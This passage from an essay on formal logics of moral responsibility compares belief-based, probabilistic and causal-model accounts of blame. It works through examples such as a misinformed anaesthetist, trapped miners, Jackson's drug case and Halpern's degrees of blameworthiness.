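The first change is that the alternative no longer has to be real. Suppose a poisoner gives a lethal dose and is certain that the patient would otherwise live, when in fact the patient would have died that day anyway. She saw to the death, believed that she did, and believed that she could have prevented it. She is therefore informationally responsible for the death that day, but not causally responsible, because causal responsibility requires a real alternative. So informational responsibility no longer always implies causal responsibility, as it did with knowledge. This would suit someone who agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require real alternatives, but Ramírez Abarca bases his categories on the principle that Frankfurt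 criticised.

The second change is that the agent no longer needs to have had a particular option in mind. Suppose a doctor has two bottles, one of antidote and one of water. She cannot tell which is which and has time to give only one. She gives neither, and the patient dies. She did not know how to prevent the death, so under the knowledge version she is not informationally responsible. Under the belief version she is, because she was certain that one of her options would work and that doing nothing would not. The belief version seems right here, since a random choice would have given the patient an even chance.

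### How sure is sure enough?

The third and fourth rows of the table group together very different people. If only full belief counts, "does not believe it is poison" covers someone who never suspected anything, someone who thought it was as likely as not to be poison, and someone who was 99% sure it was.

Requiring full belief leaves out harms that agents thought very likely, as Ramírez Abarca's own example shows. Ten miners are in shaft A or shaft B, and rescuers can block one shaft against floodwater. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. The rescuers think they hear voices in shaft A and assign a probability of 0.91 to the miners being there. Suppose they block shaft B anyway, and the miners are in A. The rescuers thought this act was 91% likely to drown the miners, and it did. They are still not informationally responsible, because they did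 not fully believe that it would. In Ramírez Abarca's analysis, the 0.91 matters only for a separate "ought" based on expected value.

Threshold belief corrects this. At a threshold of 0.85, rescuers who block shaft B believe that they are drowning the miners. Threshold belief also makes false beliefs common, because an unlikely event is now enough to make a belief false.

The drawback of threshold belief is that an agent can believe each of several claims without believing that they are all true, as the case of the two vials showed. Suppose a nurse gives three patients one vial each, and each vial independently has a 0.9 probability of holding medicine. She believes of each injection that it is safe, but she does not believe that all three are safe, because the probability of that is only 0.729.

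With more patients, her beliefs contradict one another. For 19 patients, the probability that at least one vial holds poison is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.865. She believes that someone will die, but also believes of each patient that this one will not. If one patient dies, she is informationally responsible, under the formula with act and belief, for the fact that at least one patient died, but not for the death of the patient who did. If 19 nurses had each given one of the vials, none of them would be informationally responsible for anything. With safer vials and a higher threshold, the problem still arises, but it takes more patients. If each vial is 99% safe and the threshold is 0.95, it appears at 299 patients.

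One response is to make belief depend on a question. In *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (2025), an agent believes whatever follows from the most informative answer that is probable enough. The nurse could then answer yes to "Is this vial safe?" without answering yes to "Are they all safe?" That may describe people well, but whether she believed she was harming someone would then depend on whether one asks about a single injection or the whole round, and a theory of responsibility would have to explain which question counts.

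### Acting with a chance of success

Another response is to put the probability in the formula and leave out the word "believes". *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen 2011) uses an operator that is true of an agent and an outcome φ when the agent makes a choice that, by its own estimate, has a chance of at least *c* of bringing about φ.

Broersen assumes that agents always know what they are choosing but can be wrong about what others are choosing at the same time. For example, someone tries to open a door, thinking it unlikely that anyone is holding it shut from the other side. The agent assigns a probability to each choice available to each other agent, and nature can count as one of these agents. Since the choices are independent, the agent multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of each combination, then adds up the probabilities of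 the combinations in which φ comes about.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a vial that holds poison with probability 0.1, and a colleague will use an antidote with probability 0.5. The patient dies only if the vial holds poison and the colleague doesn't use the antidote. By giving the vial, the nurse has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of killing the patient, who survives with probability 0.95. If she withholds it, the chance of death is 0.

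The failure of conjunction is no longer a paradox, because no threshold turns the chances into beliefs that contradict one another. If an agent acts with a chance of at least 0.9 of achieving each of three outcomes, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.3, so the agent has a chance of at least 0.7 of achieving all three. If the outcomes are independent and each has a chance of exactly 0.9, the chance of achieving all three is 0.729.

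In this logic, seeing to it that φ is the same as acting with a chance of 1 of bringing about φ, because Broersen requires agents to give a positive probability to every choice that others actually have. No agent can therefore be certain of a result and wrong about it. This excludes the poisoner who is certain that a harmless vial is deadly, and the logic can represent her only as nearly certain. Like the belief formula, a formula with the chance operator can hold even if φ does not occur, so responsibility for a harm still requires a separate condition that the harm occurred.

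Broersen then defines an *attempt*. An agent's choice is an attempt at φ if no other available choice has a higher chance of bringing about φ and at least one has a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot, although the chance is tiny, because not buying one gives no chance. He compares choices so that no choice can be an attempt at both φ and not-φ. If any choice with some chance of φ, short of certainty, counted as an attempt at φ, it would usually also count as an attempt at not-φ.

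Under this definition, an agent can attempt an outcome that nobody wants. Giving the vial has a 0.05 chance of killing the patient and withholding it has none, so the nurse who gives it attempts to kill the patient. She also attempts to cure the patient, since only giving the vial can do that. Likewise, someone who buys a lottery ticket attempts to lose the price of the ticket. The definition identifies the best available means to an outcome, but an attempt in the ordinary sense also requires an intention, which belongs to motivational responsibility.

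### Raising the chance of harm

Probabilities may also explain why non-probabilistic definitions of responsibility disagree. Streit compares two of these in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*. Naumov and Tao's simple definition, which has no knowledge condition, requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome whatever others did. Sergot's requires only that the agent could have prevented it given what the others actually did.

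Sergot supports his version with an example about a vase. Alice and Bob can each carry it outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice takes it out, Bob does not, and it rains. Alice seems clearly responsible. She is not responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition, because Bob might have taken the vase out if she had left it inside. She is responsible under Sergot's, because Bob in fact left it alone.

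Streit gives a counterexample to both definitions. Alice and Bob each load a gun with a bullet or a blank and shoot the same person. Two bullets are sure to kill, one might kill, and blanks are harmless. Both choose bullets, and the victim dies. If Alice had used a blank, Bob's bullet might still have killed the victim, so she could not have prevented the death on either definition. The same is true of Bob, and neither of them saw to the death alone.

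According to Streit, all these definitions rest on the intuition that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had an option that would have made the outcome less likely. One can compare the agent's options while holding the others' actual choices fixed or while leaving those choices open. Suppose one bullet kills half the time, two always kill, and Alice and Bob each choose a bullet. If Bob's choice is held fixed, Alice's bullet raises the chance of death from 0.5 to 1. If his choice is left open, her bullet still adds 0.5, however likely he is to choose one. Alice is therefore responsible under both comparisons.

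Both readings also make Alice responsible for the vase. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of rain and a 0.5 chance that Bob takes the vase out. The chance that the vase is ruined is then 0.3 if Alice takes it out and 0.15 if she does not. With Bob's choice held fixed, the chances are 0.3 and 0. Streit states that the first reading gives this result for any positive probabilities, but this holds only if the chance of rain does not depend on what Alice does.

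The definitions without probabilities are extreme cases of these two:

| | Others' choices left open | Others' choices held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative had chance 0 of the outcome | Naumov and Tao | Sergot |
| The actual choice had chance 1 of the outcome | seeing to an avoidable outcome | a new definition |

The new definition makes Alice and Bob responsible for the shooting because, given the other's bullet, each made the death certain when a blank would have left it uncertain. Streit concludes that trading counterexamples cannot settle which definition is correct, since that depends on the situation. If the agent knows what the others will do, it makes sense to hold their choices fixed. Otherwise, their choices should stay open. This is convincing about the two readings, though anyone judging a real case must still decide how much the agent knew.

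Streit uses objective chances and leaves subjective probabilities to later work. Substituting the agent's own probabilities, while leaving others' choices open, gives a belief-based condition that needs no threshold. The outcome must have occurred, and the agent must have had an option it considered less likely to lead to that outcome.

This improves on the knowledge condition in the case of the driver who is 99% sure that the truck is slow. If she slows down and they collide, she is responsible, because she thought that speeding up was much less likely to cause a collision. If she speeds up and the truck turns out to be fast, she is not responsible, unless she could have pulled off the road. If she could have, she is responsible for a collision that she thought 1% likely, because she had an option with no risk.

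The size of the difference in risk does not affect whether the agent is responsible, and neither does anything the agent stood to gain or lose by choosing differently. A nurse working alone who gives a vial with a 0.1 chance of holding poison is responsible if the patient dies, because withholding it carried no risk of death. The comparison leaves out the 0.9 chance of a cure, which was her reason for giving it.

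## Does doing what seemed best excuse a bad outcome?

Like the nurse, the anaesthetist took a risk because the treatment would probably help. Her patient's chart wrongly recorded that he had fasted. He had eaten, and the anaesthetic killed him. Withholding it would have kept him alive whether or not he had eaten, so she knew how to prevent his death and is blamable in Naumov and Tao's sense. She is also responsible if the test is whether she had an option she thought less likely to kill him. Yet few people would blame her. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen trace her excuse to what she ought to have done given her beliefs, which can be calculated in their logic.

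### The anaesthetist's three oughts

In the model, the patient either eats or fasts. The anaesthetist, who cannot tell which, then gives the anaesthetic or withholds it. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to his having fasted, and each of the four possible courses of events has a value.

| | He has fasted (0.9) | He has eaten (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| She gives it | 1 (ready for surgery) | −1 (he dies) |
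| She withholds it | 0 (not ready) | 0 (not ready) |

In fact he has eaten and she gives it. To find the expected value of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products:

- Giving it: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- Withholding it: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

Each outcome has a single value for everyone concerned, whatever the anaesthetist's own preferences. The values would be the same for an anaesthetist who did not care whether her patients lived.

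The logic has three "ought" operators. Under each one, an agent ought to see to something if all of the agent's best options result in it. The operators differ in how they rank the options.

- The *objective ought* ranks them by their value in the actual state. The patient has eaten, so withholding has value 0 and giving has value −1. She objectively ought to withhold.
- The *subjective ought* compares them in every state she cannot rule out. One option beats another if it is at least as good in all of those states and better in at least one. Giving is better if he has fasted and worse if he has eaten, so neither option beats the other. Subjectively, she is free to do either.
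- The *doxastic ought* ranks them by expected value on her own probabilities. Since 0.8 is more than 0, she doxastically ought to give it.

In this logic, an agent always knows what it doxastically ought to do and always has an option that it knows will achieve this. Neither is guaranteed for what it objectively ought to do. For example, the anaesthetist does not know that she objectively ought to withhold, because for all she knows the patient has fasted.

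Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also hold that an agent who does not know how to fulfil an obligation should, in principle, have an excuse. That excuse does not apply to her, because she knew how to withhold an anaesthetic. She did not know that she objectively ought to withhold it.

### Acting without full belief

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen excuse her for acting on a false but justified belief, but she doesn't hold that belief in their model. Believing something there means giving it probability 1, and she gives only 0.9 to the patient having fasted.

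Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent the mistaken chart with *conditional belief*, which describes what an agent would have believed after learning something. The agent believes φ conditional on ψ if the probability of φ is 1 given ψ and the rest of its information. If the anaesthetist had learned that the patient had eaten, she would have fully believed that she was killing him. If she had learned that he had fasted, she would have fully believed that she objectively ought to give the anaesthetic. They count this second belief as part of her excuse, along with the doxastic ought and the fact that she did not know he had eaten.

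An anaesthetist's belief that she ought to give the anaesthetic if her patient has fasted does very little to excuse her, because she would hold it however likely she thought it was that he had fasted. She would hold it even if she were 99% sure that he had eaten. If she then gave the anaesthetic without learning that he had fasted, nobody would excuse her.

The real anaesthetist learned only that the chart recorded a fast. She could not have learned that her patient had fasted, because he had not. Suppose that before reading the chart she thought he was as likely as not to have fasted, and that such charts are right nine times in ten whether or not the patient has fasted. Reading it would then raise her probability that he had fasted from 0.5 to 0.9. The chart helps to excuse her because it raises this probability, and so raises the expected value of giving the anaesthetic.

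Conditional belief is more useful for an anaesthetist who was certain that her patient had fasted. She gave probability 0 to his having eaten, so if she learned that he had, the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from unconditional ones, so even an agent who was certain can change their mind.

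### How bad is a death?

With these values, the patient's death is only as bad as his being ready for surgery is good. If *p* is the probability that he has fasted, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. So she ought to give it even if she thinks there is a 49% chance that it will kill him.

Suppose instead that a death has the value −20. The expected value of giving it becomes

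*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20,

which is positive only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 0.952. At 0.9 it is −1.1, so she doxastically ought to withhold. She has read the same chart, is just as confident and does the same thing, but the doxastic ought no longer excuses her. At a threshold of 0.85 she still believes that he has fasted, so having that belief cannot be enough to make the act right.

The objective and subjective verdicts stay the same because they depend only on how the outcomes rank, and a death was already the worst outcome.

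One could also question the value of withholding, since the patient urgently needs surgery and delay might be dangerous. If withholding has a value of −10, giving the anaesthetic is better whenever 21*p* − 20 is above −10, or *p* is above 10/21 (about 0.476). At a probability of 0.9, she ought to give it after all. Anyone excusing a real anaesthetist in this way would have to defend the values as well as the probability.

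### Horty's coins

The subjective ought seems to give no guidance in this example, since it permits everything. The subjective ought comes from work on three puzzles by John Horty, the logician who built the utilitarian version of stit logic that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen extend. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes the puzzles. Someone puts a coin on a table and hides it. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for not betting.

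Suppose the agent gets €5 for not betting. The best option is still to bet heads if the coin shows heads and tails if it shows tails. One of the bets is best in either case, so the agent knows that it objectively ought to bet. But it does not know which bet to make, and by betting it may lose a sure €5.

If not betting pays €10, the sensible choice is not to bet, because that pays as much as winning and is certain. But when the coin shows heads, betting heads is objectively just as good, so it is not true that the agent objectively ought to refrain.

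If not betting pays nothing, the agent knows that it objectively ought to win. But it doesn't know which option will win, so this knowledge is no use to it.

Horty's solution sorts acts into types, such as "betting heads", that are available in all the states the agent cannot tell apart, and defines an *epistemic ought* in terms of these types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that in his models the ordinary knowledge operator cannot express that an agent knows what it is doing. They drop the types and use the subjective ought. When not betting pays €5, none of the three options beats another, so the agent is free to choose. When it pays €10, the agent subjectively ought not to bet. When it pays nothing, either bet beats not betting, so the agent subjectively ought to bet, even though it may lose.

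This removes the puzzles, but the subjective ought still doesn't favour any option in many cases where the agent has useful information. Suppose not betting pays €5 and the agent is 70% sure that the coin shows heads. Betting heads is worth €7 on average, so the agent doxastically ought to bet heads, but the subjective ought still permits all three options.

### Does any ought imply another?

None of the three oughts implies either of the others. The anaesthetist objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic but has no subjective or doxastic obligation to do so. She doxastically ought to give it but has no objective or subjective obligation to do so. In the coin puzzle where not betting pays €10, the agent has a subjective obligation not to bet but no objective obligation not to.

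Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's counterexample to the remaining step, from the subjective to the doxastic ought, changes the anaesthetist's values and probabilities. If the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If he has eaten, both are worth 0. Giving it is never worse and may be better, so she subjectively ought to give it. But the counterexample also makes the probability that he has fasted depend on her choice, at 0.1 if she gives the anaesthetic and 0.9 if she withholds it. The expected values are then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for withholding it, so she doxastically ought to withhold it.

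These probabilities are odd, because her choice now cannot change whether he ate earlier. If she uses the same probability *p* for both acts, giving is worth 2*p* and withholding is worth *p*, so giving is better unless *p* is 0. More generally, the subjective ought implies the doxastic one if the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act and every state has a positive probability, because an option that is never worse and is better in some states then has a higher expected value.

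### Choosing what is certainly not best

With the original values, the anaesthetist does what is probably objectively right but is unlucky. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case in which a sensible doctor does something she knows is not objectively best. Mason quotes his version in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and she can give him drug A, B or C. Drug B will partly cure him. One of A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell from her evidence which is which. If she does nothing, the complaint will be permanent.

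Jackson's case does not depend on exact values, but some illustrative ones make it easier to compare the options.

| | A cures, C kills (0.5) | C cures, A kills (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jill doxastically ought to give John drug B, though she knows that she objectively ought not to, because one of A and C would be better whichever state is actual. The subjective ought requires only that she give him some drug, since B ranks above doing nothing but neither above nor below A or C. It therefore permits her to give him a drug that is as likely as not to kill him.

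The case of the ten trapped miners has the same form. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it from Derek Parfit in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), and Parfit credited it to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. The rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten miners if they are in that shaft and none if they are in the other, or block neither, which drowns exactly one. If the probability that the miners are in shaft A is *p*, the expected number saved is 10*p* for blocking A, 10(1 − *p*) for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither. Blocking neither is best unless *p* is above 0.9 or below 0.1. In Ramírez Abarca's version, *p* is 0.91, so blocking A saves 9.1 miners on average, slightly more than blocking neither.

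This case has the same structure as the coin puzzle in which not betting pays €5; only the numbers differ. Horty's agent knows that it objectively ought to bet, and the rescuers seem to know that they objectively ought to block a shaft. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), a blog post, rejects this conclusion. The conclusion depends on the rule that if one ought to do something, one also ought to do whatever that entails. Blocking shaft A entails blocking a shaft, but one can also block a shaft by blocking the wrong one and drowning everyone. According to the post, it cannot be that the rescuers ought to do something that would kill all the miners, so the rule must be wrong. The reply is attractive, but adopting it means changing Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic, because the rule holds for all three of its operators.

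### One ought or several?

Kolodny and MacFarlane use the miners to raise a paradox. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, so they think they ought to block neither. They also think that if the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in shaft B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts their first judgment.

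A logic with several kinds of "ought" can resolve the paradox by giving the word two meanings. It can then be true both that the rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft that holds the miners and that they doxastically ought (given what they believe) to block neither.

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that we can't make sense of advice if "ought" has separate doxastic and objective senses. Suppose the rescuers decide to block neither shaft, and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with them. But if the rescuers meant the doxastic "ought" and the adviser meant the objective one, both were right and they didn't disagree.

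Two meanings of "ought" may not be enough, either. Suppose the adviser does not know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about how water will flow through the shafts. The rescuers think that leaving both shafts open will drown only one miner. The adviser knows that leaving both open will save all ten or drown all ten, depending on where they are, and that blocking A will limit the deaths to one. "You ought to block A" is good advice. But blocking A is neither what the rescuers objectively ought to do, because some other option would save everyone, nor what they ought to do on their own information. Cases like this lead to what Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

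Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that "ought" has one meaning and that the rescuers' reasoning is invalid. They deny that modus ponens, the rule that "if p, then q" and p together imply q, holds for every ordinary "if". This is a serious drawback of their view, although they argue that most everyday uses of the rule still work.

Someone who prefers to distinguish several senses of "ought" could accept that there are many. The adviser's remark concerns what one agent ought to do given what another agent knows, and logic can express such combinations. Naumov and Tao's duty to warn, for example, already combines what one coalition knows with what another can do. This approach would give the adviser's remark a definite meaning, but it would not explain why the remark sounds like a disagreement.

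### Facts, evidence or belief?

Moral philosophers who think there is only one "ought" disagree about what determines it. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, sorts their answers into three groups. *Objectivists* think that whether an act is wrong depends only on how the world is. *Subjectivists* think it depends only on the agent's perspective, which some identify with the agent's beliefs and others with the agent's evidence. *Ecumenists* think it depends on both.

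Graham gives a partial defence of objectivism. In his example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All Chen's evidence indicates that the light will come on and nothing else will happen, but someone has connected the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Subjectivists generally think flipping the switch would not be wrong, while objectivists generally think it would be wrong but Chen would not be to blame. Objectivists point out that blameless wrongdoing is common. If you take someone's coat from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like yours, and you had no way of knowing it wasn't, you have violated their property rights, but it would be absurd for them to be indignant with you.

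The anaesthetist's case fits this pattern, so objectivists have no trouble with it. Jill's case is harder for them because she knows the relevant fact, which is that drug B is not the best treatment.

Michael Zimmerman uses this against them. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?*, considers whether obligation is about maximising actual value, maximising expected value, or doing what one thinks will maximise actual value. He defends a refined version of the expected-value answer, in which the agent's evidence largely determines its obligations. He calls this the Prospective View. Smith, in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

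1. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug B.
2. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.
3. If objectivism is true, giving drug B is certain to be wrong, and Jill can work this out.
4. So objectivism is false.

Objectivists can reject the second step. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* defends the view that a conscientious person cares about how wrong an act is, not only whether it is wrong. To apply this to the table of values for Jill's drugs, suppose an act is wrong to the extent that its value falls short of the best available. Drug B always falls short by 2. Drug A falls short by 0 if it is the cure and by 1,010 if it is the poison, which is 505 on average. Jill then chooses drug B, which is certain to be slightly wrong, over drug A, which has an even chance of being terribly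 wrong.

On this measure, the act with the smallest expected shortfall is always the act with the highest expected value, because the expected value of the best option is the same whatever she does. Objectivists can therefore recommend exactly the choices that Zimmerman does. However, measuring wrongness by a shortfall in value suits theories that define right acts by their consequences. A theory based on rights or promises would need another way to measure how wrong each act is.

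Objectivists need degrees of wrongness to answer another common complaint, that their theory cannot guide anyone who lacks the facts. G. E. Moore's answer was that people are justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this does not help with the miners, because we ought to block neither shaft even though doing so is certain not to be best. They also think it fails for a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Speeding through is very probably best, since there is very probably no car coming, but the driver is not justified in saying she ought to do it. Similarly, if a death has the value −20, the anaesthetist should withhold the anaesthetic even though there is a 0.9 probability that giving it is objectively right.

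Graham gives a better answer. People who care only about their own well-being can use an objective theory of well-being, such as hedonism, to evaluate the possible outcomes, then apply a reasonable decision theory to those evaluations and act on the result. A conscientious person can use an objective moral theory in the same way. A critic might object that the moral theory then guides action only with help from a decision theory. Graham replies that subjective theories also need help, since nobody can apply them without deductive reasoning. Graham's answer seems right, but it requires a moral theory that specifies how much worse one outcome is than another. A list of right and wrong acts would not be enough to show that the driver should slow down.

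Subjectivists have to choose whether obligation depends on the agent's evidence or on her beliefs. In 1939, W. D. Ross gave up objectivism for the view that obligation depends on what the agent thinks is best. Zimmerman rejects this view in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. Jill's case shows one problem with it. She doesn't think any particular drug is best, and certainly not B, so on this view she has no obligation to give any particular one.

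In a better version, the agent ought to choose the act with the highest expected value, given their degrees of belief. This is Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's doxastic ought. It is not purely subjective in Graham's sense, because the value of each outcome does not depend on the agent. Similarly, Graham classes Jackson as an ecumenist because, in Jackson's view, wrongness depends on both the agent's beliefs about non-moral matters and the objective value of the outcomes.

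### Do these views disagree about blame?

All of them can excuse the anaesthetist. To see whether they ever disagree about blame, we have to separate the facts, her evidence and her beliefs. Suppose the values are the original ones, with −1 for a death. An anaesthetist who thinks her patient has probably fasted assigns fasting a probability of 0.9, and one who thinks he has probably eaten assigns it 0.1. For the second, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. All three anaesthetists below give it.

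| | Wrong on the facts? | Wrong on her evidence? | Wrong on her beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misled*: the chart wrongly records a fast, she trusts it, and he dies | yes | no | no |
| *Careless*: the chart correctly records a meal, she misreads it as a fast, and he dies | yes | yes | no |
| *Callous*: the chart wrongly records a meal, she trusts it but does not care, and he is fine | no | yes | yes |

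The views may disagree about blame, depending on whether people can be to blame only for wrong acts. If they can be to blame only for those, an objectivist cannot blame the callous anaesthetist for giving the anaesthetic, because given the facts it was the right thing to do. That would be hard to accept, since she thought she was probably killing her patient, and only luck prevented it.

Graham rejects this link between blame and wrongness. In his account, objectivists can hold that flipping the switch would be wrong but that Chen would be to blame for not flipping it, because she thinks she could help Gomez without making anyone worse off. In the same way, an objectivist can blame the callous anaesthetist for an act that turned out to be right. Without the link, objectivists and their opponents can agree about blame in every case and disagree only about which acts are wrong.

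That dispute can still matter to the people harmed. If the misled anaesthetist did wrong, the patient's family might reasonably think she owes them an apology or some other remedy, just as someone who takes the wrong coat by mistake has to return it. If she did nothing wrong, it is less clear what she would be apologising for. But this does not settle which view is right, because people can also owe something for damage they caused permissibly.

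The case of the careless anaesthetist raises a disagreement about blame that is harder to resolve. She misread the chart, then did what was best given her own probabilities. If that is a full excuse, she is excused. Someone who thinks obligation depends on the evidence will deny that she has this excuse. A defender of the belief view can reply that she is to blame for misreading the chart but not for what she did afterwards. Her blame then depends on whether her ignorance was her own fault.

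Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic does not distinguish the careless anaesthetist from the misled one, because both give a probability of 0.9 to the patient's having fasted and the logic does not require that probability to fit the evidence. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's informal account, the excuse applies to a *justified* belief. To express this, the logic would need a second set of probabilities, those supported by the anaesthetist's evidence, and a requirement that giving the anaesthetic was also best according to them.

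## How much blame follows from the probabilities an agent held?

An excuse based on expected value is all or nothing. If a death has the value −20, the anaesthetist ought to give the anaesthetic when she is 96% sure that her patient has fasted, but not when she is 95% sure. Few people would blame her much more for giving it at 95% than at 96%. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and several co-authors have proposed measures of responsibility and blame that range from 0 to 1.

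They use causal models instead of games or stit logic. A causal model consists of variables and equations. For a nurse with a vial that may hold poison, the variables could be whether she gives it, whether it holds poison, whether a colleague uses an antidote, and whether the patient dies. In one equation, the patient dies exactly when the nurse gives the vial, it holds poison and the colleague does nothing. To find out what would have happened had she withheld it, one sets that variable to "withheld", leaves the rest of the model unchanged and solves the equations again. The patient then lives, so the death depended on her act.

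### Votes and firing squads

This simple test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needed. Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so by this test nobody's vote caused it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) start from a definition of cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl that allows some other facts to be changed before applying the test. If five of the other voters had chosen Mr G, the result would have been 6–5, and each of Mr B's remaining votes would have been decisive. Each of the 11 votes is therefore a cause.

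Chockler and Halpern define an act's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 vote, *k* is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 and each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has responsibility 1/501.

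The measure is fairly crude. Chockler and Halpern point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have responsibility 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible. They also imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person responsibility 1/2 and propose weights that would shift responsibility to the heavier dumper. But by their own definition each has responsibility 1, with or without the weights, because the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing. The weights would help if the porch could bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then have collapsed it, and the weighted figures would be 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each.

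Degree of responsibility depends only on the facts. To bring in the agent's state of mind, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given the agent's epistemic state before acting. One takes each situation the agent considers possible, multiplies its probability by the responsibility the act would have there, and adds up the results. Suppose Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and thinks four situations equally likely:

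- Billy's rock has already broken the bottle (responsibility 0).
- Their rocks will hit it together (1/2).
- Hers will hit first (1).
- Billy will not throw (1).

Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 5/8.

Responsibility and degree of blame can differ, as they do in a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live bullet, the others held blanks, and nobody knew which rifle had the live bullet. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In Naumov and Tao's logic, none of them is blamable.

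Responsibility and blame differ the most when an agent is certain of something false. If the marksman with the live bullet was certain that he had a blank, he has responsibility 1 and blame 0. If a marksman with a blank was certain that he had the live bullet, he has responsibility 0 and blame 1, so an agent can be to blame in this sense without having caused any harm.

An agent's degree of blame also depends on whether the probabilities are taken before the act or after its outcome is known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Joe sprays, there is a 0.1 chance that spraying will give the neighbour a cold he would otherwise have avoided, so Joe's degree of blame is 0.1. Of every 100 neighbours exposed to the spray, 30 would catch a cold, and 10 of those would have stayed well without it. Once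 the neighbour has a cold, then, Joe's degree of blame on the updated probabilities is 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's definition uses the earlier probabilities, which seems right for judging Joe's choice, though the later ones may be better for working out what he owes.

### How much difference the act made

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measures leave out the agent's intentions and what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply both. They begin by comparing the act with one alternative. On the agent's probabilities, how much likelier did the act make the outcome? Call this difference δ, and count it as 0 if the act made the outcome no likelier. They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost more:

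*blameworthiness relative to the alternative* = δ × (*N* − *extra cost of the alternative*) / *N*

*N* is a number greater than the cost of any available act. The larger *N* is, the less the cost matters. The agent's *degree of blameworthiness* for the outcome is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

In their example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths, because pulling the lever would not have prevented them. The agent's blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever costs nothing, and 0.8 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.48 if pulling it costs 4 more than doing nothing and *N* is 10.

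This definition corrects two faults in the earlier ones, which left out the size of a risk and the burden of avoiding it. If the driver was 99% sure that the truck was slow and slowed down anyway, her blameworthiness for the collision is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If she speeds up and the truck turns out to be fast, her blameworthiness is 0, or 0.01 if she could have pulled off the road. Naumov and Tao's definition had these the wrong way round. Being able to stay at home doesn't make her very blameworthy either, since she would have had to give up a day's plans to avoid a small risk.

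However, the cost factor makes the result partly arbitrary. Raising *N* from 10 to 100 raises the blameworthiness for the sixth death from 0.48 to 0.77. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation and accept that the choice is somewhat subjective. The modeller also has some freedom in deciding what counts as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's list includes effort, danger and emotional upheaval, and in their example Bob is not very blameworthy for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

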